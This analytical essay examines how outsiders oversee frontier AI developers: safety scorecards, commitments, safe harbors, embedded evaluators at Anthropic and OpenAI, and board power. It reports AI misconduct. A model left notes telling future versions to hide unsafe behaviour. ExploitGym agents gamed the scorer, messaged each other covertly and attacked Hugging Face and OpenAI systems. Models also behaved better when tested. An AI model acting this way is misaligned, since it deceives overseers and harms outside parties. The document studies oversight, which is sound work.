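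Other companies were less responsive. By the summer of 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine, had published a policy, and OpenAI had released its policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI's founder wouldn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately.

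Scorecards have also led some companies to answer questions. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time. xAI stopped answering it in 2026. Taking part is one of the Index's indicators, so a company can raise its grade a little by completing the survey.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions. The reviewers liked its detailed definitions and its plans for outside review. If a company can weaken its most demanding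 promise and still get a better grade, the scorecard gives it little reason to keep that promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put the retreat in its headline, which may have embarrassed the companies more than the grades did.

Meta's improvement has a different likely cause. The reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI changed after a leadership reshuffle.

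Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose, gives another reason for caution. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that the industry remains opaque about training data, computing power, how people use the models and how the models affect society. Many of these areas stayed opaque through three years of scoring. Companies may have more to lose by disclosing this information than by scoring poorly.

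### Have developers kept their commitments?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangerous capabilities and report their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met.

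The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. On the three indicators for this, the 16 companies together earned about eight of a possible 48 points, and 11 of them earned none.

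A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything about how they kept them. So the study shows that outsiders couldn't confirm about half of what the companies had promised, and the share the companies kept could be a good deal higher than the share outsiders could confirm.

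A high score doesn't show that a commitment worked, either. OpenAI might have tested its models just as much without promising the White House anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Scoring also can't catch a company that rewrites its promise before breaking it, as the four developers did with their pledges to pause.

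### What public products don't show

Researchers who wait for a model's release start testing it late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Researchers without a testing agreement start even later. Outsiders could not have discovered that OpenAI's agents were about to attack Hugging Face by using a public product, because those agents were running in an internal test. Outsiders also never got to try the withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra.

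Some valuable tests are difficult for outsiders to run, even on released models. One is a human uplift trial, in which one group of people uses an AI system, another uses ordinary tools, and researchers compare how well each group performs a dangerous or closely related task. The Index found that no company had run such a trial on its flagship model. An outside team could run one on a public product, but the model's safeguards would be on, so the trial would show what an ordinary user could do rather than what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The company might also mistake the participants for people planning a crime and close their accounts.

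The Federation of American Scientists warns that companies can restrict the accounts researchers need, and that they forbid some research that would be useful for national security. Researchers can study open-weight models without a developer's account, but the best of these models may lag behind the ones that matter most. In April 2026, DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, had no model among the ten most capable by the Index's measure. A weakness in an older open model may not exist in a newer closed one, and a safeguard that works on the open model may fail on the closed one.

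### Protection for good-faith testing

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 proposal, asked developers for two promises. The first, a "legal safe harbor", is not to sue researchers who test a company's models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a "technical safe harbor", is not to close those researchers' accounts for this work. Neither promise would protect someone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules, so companies could still act against misuse.

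At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith, and the proposal objected to this. Who decides matters because a company is a poor judge of a researcher's motives when she has just embarrassed it.

Companies have been slow to adopt the idea. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and that developers' policies often discouraged outside testing. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a standard set of protections that any company can adopt. Those that do promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, and to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work.

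CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic kept their own rules and didn't respond to the publication's request for comment. OpenAI selects outside testers from applicants and decides what work to give them, which for some is as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy limits researchers to what is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists and has them notify the company before telling anyone else. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing.

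Rules like these suit security holes, which a researcher can prove once and the company can close, much better than they suit other safety research. Someone studying whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may need hundreds of conversations to find a pattern, and there may be no single fault to report. US federal prosecution policy has the same gap. Since 2022 the Justice Department has said it won't prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

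A promise not to sue also doesn't prevent a company from canceling a researcher's account, which is easier than suing and usually enough to stop a study.

### One result for every developer, or for none

The main advantage of outside work is that every developer can use it, so its value depends on how many do. Suppose five developers each have a one in five chance of adopting a new safeguard. The expected number of adoptions is one, about the same as for an insider whose own company is certain to use her work. If each developer's chance rises to three in five, the expected number rises to three. An outsider may therefore gain more by making her work easy to adopt, with clean code and measured overhead, than by making it slightly better.

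Researchers inside developers have far more resources than outsiders. The newsletter Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Less than a decade earlier, a university could train a language model on a handful of chips. Academic peer review also slows outsiders down. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Many researchers publish without review instead, but this gives developers an easy excuse to dismiss results they don't like.

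The gap in resources limits some kinds of outside work more than others. Inventing a new way to train large models safely may require computing power that only developers have. Benchmarks and jailbreak research need access to the latest models but not the means to build one. Checking whether a company has published the policy it promised takes only a web browser and some time. Outsiders probably have the best chance of influencing developers through these last two kinds of work, but developers can make even those harder by restricting accounts or publishing less.

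## How much access can outside evaluators get without losing independence?

Outside researchers invited by a developer can examine partly trained models, training data and records of agents at work, which ordinary customers can't see. But they need the company's permission, and the company usually reads their reports before the public does. The best terms so far are METR's at Anthropic, where it can see nearly as much as an employee and publish conclusions that the company can't veto. Anthropic offered those terms voluntarily, though, and no law would stop it from withdrawing them.

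### What a test of the finished model misses

Until recently, developers called in evaluators after training and shortly before launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. The evaluators would try to make the model do something dangerous, then report what it could do. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that such assessments help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots.

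This kind of test can show whether a criminal could misuse the product, but it reveals much less about how the model came to behave as it does. For example, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had begun leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who had only seen the released model would have had no reason to look for such notes. Similarly, John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade Research, says that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only someone with the training data and logs can tell whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

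A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, as Apollo Research and OpenAI found in earlier joint work. An evaluator can partly get around this by reading logs of the model's ordinary work inside the company, but only the developer has those logs.

Developers also use new models themselves before releasing them. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, and that testing them just before release is therefore an inadequate way to manage the risk. OpenAI's agents provided a good example in July 2026.

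### The attack on Hugging Face

Early that month OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken this way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

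METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated then posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the benchmark's scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to forge the codes, but believed the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

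About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so tests of finished products would not have covered it. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling, but its safeguards against hacking were switched off for the benchmark.

TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, think OpenAI could have avoided the attack if outsiders had been permanently inside the company watching its safety tests. That may be too optimistic, because two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier, without success, and an embedded evaluator might have fared no better. Unlike the employees, though, she could have published the warning if her contract allowed it.

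### What METR could and couldn't examine

On 29 July OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide it. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR's answer was largely yes, because of the impossible tasks. This seems to be true, although it also suits OpenAI.

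METR's scope excluded several more awkward questions: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were. The agreed dates also excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. So METR could explain in great detail what the agents did, but couldn't judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

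Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted the gaps in its data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. The team spoke to nine researchers in some depth. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself or run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. METR thought the extra visits greatly strengthened the report, but OpenAI could have chosen not to share more than the first 285 transcripts.

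METR says it took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000 over the six days. Three people could not have read so many transcripts, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR noticed that the copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it couldn't rule out that the copies had lied.

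OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR says it noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100.

In a footnote to the report, METR writes that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in again. This affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions.

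The footnote describes a trade-off that gets worse as access improves. Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether to keep a critical passage in her report. Let *v* be the passage's value to the public, *A* the value of the future work she could do with continued access, and *q* the amount by which keeping the passage raises her chance of losing that access. Even if she cares only about informing the public, she will cut the passage when

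$$q \times A > v$$

Suppose future access is worth 100 to an evaluator, and publishing a passage raises her chance of losing it by three percentage points. She will cut the passage if publishing it is worth less than 3 to her. If the developer then offers access worth 300, she will cut it if it is worth less than 9. Better access makes her more timid, even though her motives haven't changed. To prevent this, an agreement has to lower the added chance of losing access (*q*) as well as raise the value of access (*A*).

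METR's report kept some independence even though OpenAI could redact it and, as both sides knew, could have refused METR future access or stopped its free credits. The report was unflattering, and it alarmed Jacob Coxon enough that he left Anthropic days after reading it. METR was also allowed to describe the terms, which helped readers judge what it might have missed. The report is good evidence for its findings, but readers can infer much less from its omissions.

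### Anthropic's terms

In his 12 September essay, Dario Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that in negotiations with evaluators, both companies had sought significant control over what could be published because they were worried about their trade secrets. Someone familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

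On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data or legally privileged information, and they generally can't see model architectures. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will usually try to share architectural details, after internal approval, if there is a strong enough reason. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

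METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. These terms lower *q* a little, because Anthropic would have to end the arrangement to punish METR, and people would notice.

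Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Middle-tier evaluators will receive less information but have similar publication rights. Bottom-tier evaluators investigate narrow topics and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable until then. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

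According to Clubic, Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to have deep expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, freedom to publish, and real independence, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Of METR, SecureBio and Faculty, only METR comes close to meeting this standard. SecureBio doesn't yet have freedom to publish, and Anthropic pays for Faculty's work.

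### A report on Anthropic's speed

Another METR project at Anthropic, begun before the embedding, gives some idea of how the company handles an awkward finding. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out whether Anthropic's AI development had sped up. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR published its results on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI itself explained much of the speedup.

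Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that METR had formed its conclusions completely independently and that many of them matched his own. "We redacted a lot," he added in the post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about.

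His argument has some merit, since publishing a method helps rivals more than publishing a rate. But the redactions also kept out the more detailed estimates, and METR's team had some disagreements about the result, so readers have to take the headline figure largely on trust.

It isn't a very demanding test of Anthropic's tolerance either. The finding was embarrassing for a company whose chief executive had just called for slower progress, but Anthropic was two weeks from selling shares, and investors tend to like a company that is speeding up. A report that Anthropic's safeguards didn't work would be a harder test.

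### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had kept tighter control over outsiders during the summer. When METR and Redwood tested its monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that the two nonprofits couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

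The four assessors that OpenAI signed up on 16 November are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, which is when a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. They will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement. In plainer words, they are:

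- Training didn't give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion don't produce it.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. Its researchers can question intermediate versions of models and examine relevant code, datasets and training runs, including the reasoning OpenAI still has on record and the rewards the model received. Their access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because it looks bad.

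Similarly, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Suppose Apollo finds that one training task rewarded a model for deceiving its grader. OpenAI could have the details of the task removed, and readers would see the conclusion but be unable to check it. Apollo could explain how the omission affects the conclusion. But most evidence about training is a trade secret of some sort, so OpenAI will nearly always have a legitimate reason to redact it, even if its real reason is that the finding is unfavourable.

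The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. Suppose ten of the hundred engineers on a project know about a problem. If Apollo chose 12 interviewees at random, it would have about a 74% chance of reaching at least one of the ten, but if OpenAI picks the 12, the chance could be as low as zero.

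OpenAI must attest to what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently, and this rule could also expose those employees. If an engineer said that her team had stopped reading a monitor's alerts, Apollo could search the logs for unopened alerts and publish if it found any. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and OpenAI might guess who had told Apollo. After the October dismissals, employees may well withhold such information.

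If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers will take a refusal as an admission if OpenAI declines only when a statement would embarrass it, but they will learn very little from one if OpenAI declines routinely.

The other three assessors have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a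 lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests that Goodfire wants to remain separate.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read staff conversations on OpenAI's internal Slack. She asked listeners to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss the company's business only with pre-approved colleagues. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

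OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. In its announcement, OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the September White House Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge.

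Altman's wording promised more than these terms deliver. An employee doesn't need her company's approval to talk to a colleague, and the six METR staff at Anthropic have access much closer to what Altman described. But Apollo's narrow assignment will let readers check at the end whether it reached a conclusion on each of its four claims. Six people with free access to a company could easily spend four months there and have nothing definite to report.

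The table compares the main arrangements with two older kinds of inspection that rest on law.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who controls publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face attack | Messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied; interviews with researchers | METR, with free model use from OpenAI | Both, in advance | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms | OpenAI decided whether the team came back |
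| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | METR | Mostly METR | METR; Anthropic can redact narrow categories | No law obliges Anthropic to continue |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Narrow scope agreed with Anthropic | Anthropic has to approve | No law obliges Anthropic to continue |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Evidence on four claims; approved staff | Unclear | Both, in advance | Apollo, subject to redactions and attestation | It lasts four months; OpenAI would have to agree to more |
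| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR | METR, within that run | METR, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | No law obliges OpenAI to continue |
| US bank examiner | Any of the bank's records | Often the banks, through compulsory fees | The supervisor | The supervisor, which keeps most findings confidential | Not the bank |
| Auditor of a US listed company | Financial records | The company | Law and auditing standards | The auditor writes an opinion that the company has to file | The company, but it has to disclose the change and hire another auditor |

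### Who pays the evaluators?

METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article. Donors may pay out commitments over several years, so METR's annual budget hasn't necessarily grown fivefold. The money comes from donations, and METR takes no compensation from developers for its evaluations, though it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided free access and model use.

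Free use can save evaluators a lot of money. METR used about $67,000 of credits a day during the Hugging Face investigation. At that rate, a team would use nearly $17 million in 250 working days, more than all the contributions METR received in 2024. Few investigations would involve so many transcripts, but evaluators will increasingly need AI to read the output of other AI. If they had to pay for it themselves, much of the new money would go back to the developers.

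Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. It said it did so because the work was urgent and there is no settled system for paying evaluators, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but a consultancy may hope to sell a developer many other services, and a harsh safety report wouldn't help it do that. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that working unpaid isn't enough to make an evaluator independent, because it may still wonder whether an unfavourable report will lose it business.

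Pooled funding would help evaluators stay independent if each developer paid a fixed share and someone other than the developers chose the evaluators. A developer that disliked a report then couldn't cut off the evaluator's income, but it could still refuse to give the evaluator access.

More funding can't quickly increase the number of evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and the six at Anthropic make up more than a tenth of them. The same arrangement at five developers would take 30 people. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

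Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and evaluators belong to the same small community as many of the safety staff they interview. An evaluator may find it hard to criticize the work of former colleagues and friends, even if the developer doesn't pay her. These ties also help evaluators, because people who understand frontier training often learned it at a developer, and employees may tell a former colleague things they wouldn't tell a stranger. It would help if evaluators listed their staff's past employers, shareholdings and close relationships in each report, and had someone from outside the community review it.

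### Evaluators as decoration

A developer could also use evaluators for safety-washing. An announcement naming four respected evaluators looks much the same whether they can see everything or almost nothing, and few customers will read the terms. OpenAI had good reason to want reassuring news in November, because the Hugging Face attack had led to months of criticism and, that same week, a lawsuit from California. A developer that finds one evaluator too demanding can also turn to another. Experts cited by CNA worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

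The shortage of evaluators gives the best ones some protection against this. If METR stopped working with Anthropic and explained why, Anthropic would find it hard to replace METR with an evaluator of equal reputation. This loss is *L* in the first section's inequality, and it grew when Amodei and Altman made their promises in public. The prospect of this loss may be one reason Anthropic became more flexible in the negotiations. But METR can use this leverage only if it is willing to leave, and leaving would end the access it had negotiated.

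Confidentiality can also be a real obstacle to access. METR now works inside two competing companies, and it had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An engineer at either company could reasonably hesitate to share the design of an unreleased model.

So outsiders can't tell whether a developer is serious from the existence of an agreement or of redactions. Better evidence would be an evaluator's report that hurts the company in some way, followed by a change in the company's plans that outsiders can confirm. OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring might qualify if METR could check them, and METR's second monitoring assessment at OpenAI would be a good opportunity to do so.

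### Examiners whom a bank can't turn away

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to catch dangerous bets early. According to Clubic, Anthropic admits the parallel isn't perfect.

The main difference is that the bank can't refuse to be examined. US law gives federal examiners the power to look into all of a national bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. If the bank dislikes the result, it still can't end the examination, so *q* is close to zero. By contrast, any of the four companies in METR's study of internal AI agents, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), could have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

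In exchange for this access, bank examiners keep most of what they find confidential, and the public relies on the supervisor to act on it. That makes sense when the supervisor can fine a bank or restrict its business. An AI evaluator that kept its findings confidential without such powers would be of very little use to anyone but the developer. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so a right to publish matters much more to METR than it does to a bank examiner.

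Evaluators with a legal right of access may still be lenient. The Swiss supervisor, for example, failed to use its strongest powers on Credit Suisse. Companies can also sometimes choose their own inspector, even when inspectors have legal access. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a federal supervisor with a milder reputation, which Congress later abolished. Less than a year after the switch, Countrywide had to sell itself to Bank of America.

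Financial auditors resemble AI evaluators because the company they inspect usually hires and pays them. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. In 2000, it had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The same rule for AI would let Accenture test Anthropic's models or sell Anthropic consulting services, but not both.

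A listed company can dismiss its auditor, but it has to hire another, announce the change promptly and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. This is probably the easiest of an auditor's protections to extend to AI evaluators, because developers could write it into their contracts without waiting for a law. Anthropic or OpenAI could promise that if it ends or declines to renew an evaluator's access, it will announce this within a few days and let the evaluator publish its own account of why. The company could still end the arrangement, but not quietly. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers agree to private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. It would be safer for an evaluator to use those rights if the developer had also promised to disclose any decision to end its access.

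## What can directors, trustees and investors stop?

The directors of a frontier developer can dismiss its chief executive, and some boards can also block a model's release. Investors can refuse to put in more money. These powers look much stronger than anything a researcher or an evaluator has. But when OpenAI's directors used the strongest of them and dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they had to agree to his return within five days.

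Formal power is what the law and the company's charter allow someone to order, and usable power is the part of it she can exercise and still have a working company afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control a system only if they have the information, authority, independence and time to intervene. Directors have ample authority, but they usually get their information from the executives they are supposed to check, and most boards meet only a few times a year. They also need employees to stay and investors to keep funding the company.

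### OpenAI, November 2023

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. The mission was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The six directors were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

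On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chairman. Publicly, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Toner later gave examples, saying the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, based largely on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He also said the process had been rushed and the board inexperienced.

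The directors told Microsoft about Altman's removal minutes before they told the public. They made Murati interim chief executive, but she was soon working to bring Altman back. Brockman resigned the same day. Employees wanted to know what Altman had done, but the directors wouldn't give them details. Many employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year, and the deal was unlikely to go ahead without Altman.

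On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch whom most of the staff didn't know. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back.

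Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat credible. Without it, 700 people would have had to look for new jobs and give up their shares, and many would probably have changed their minds. Some later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign and didn't want to work for Microsoft, so part of the threat may have been a bluff. The directors could only have found out by refusing the staff's demands.

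The offer also took away the board's best reason to hold out. A nonprofit board can in principle let its company collapse if that serves the mission, and Toner reportedly told executives as much that weekend. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company with very little left in it, while the same people built the same technology at a company that no nonprofit controlled.

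The directors did get concessions in return. Altman and Brockman came back without their board seats, D'Angelo stayed on the board, and OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the firm found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of worries about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his removal. He rejoined the board the same month.

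These directors made several avoidable mistakes. They had no successor the staff would accept, they didn't warn their largest investor, and they gave no explanation that an employee could check. Their failure therefore doesn't prove that no board can dismiss a popular chief executive, though a better-prepared board might also have lost.

### What did Open Philanthropy's $30 million buy?

Toner's vote against Altman can be traced to a grant. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what the money funded. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year.

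The dismissal needed four of the six directors' votes and got exactly four. If someone loyal to Altman had held Toner's seat, it would have failed.

The price was low, even in hindsight. OpenAI says its nonprofit raised about $130 million in donations, so Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter of that and got a voice in the company's affairs for years. It couldn't have known in 2017 how valuable this would become. The case against the grant is that the seat changed very little when it mattered most, while the money and the endorsement helped OpenAI grow. (A later section covers whether such help speeds up dangerous AI.) The arrangement was also less independent because Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI, as Open Philanthropy disclosed.

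The grant was probably a reasonable bet, but it paid for a vote and not for the staff, legal advice and relationships with employees that a director needs to win a fight with management. A funder who got such a seat today might do well to spend as much on supporting the director as on getting the seat.

### The OpenAI Foundation since 2025

OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. That October the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The Foundation held about 26% of the shares at the time, and Microsoft about 27%.

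The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change, on conditions that include the following:

- The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and even halt a release, including when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
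- The committee's chair can't be a director of OpenAI Group, but can attend its board meetings and see the same information.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

On paper, the committee is the strongest safety body at any frontier developer. It can stop a product without dismissing anybody, so it doesn't need to risk a repeat of 2023. It isn't publicly known to have used this power. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop that nobody has used or tested as only a claim, and suggest testing it with independent observers present. They also think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops. OpenAI could publish both numbers without revealing anything about its models.

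The Foundation has strong powers but limited independence from the company it oversees. Most of its directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, so they are largely supervising themselves. Nearly all of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which were worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, so halting an important release may leave it with less to give away.

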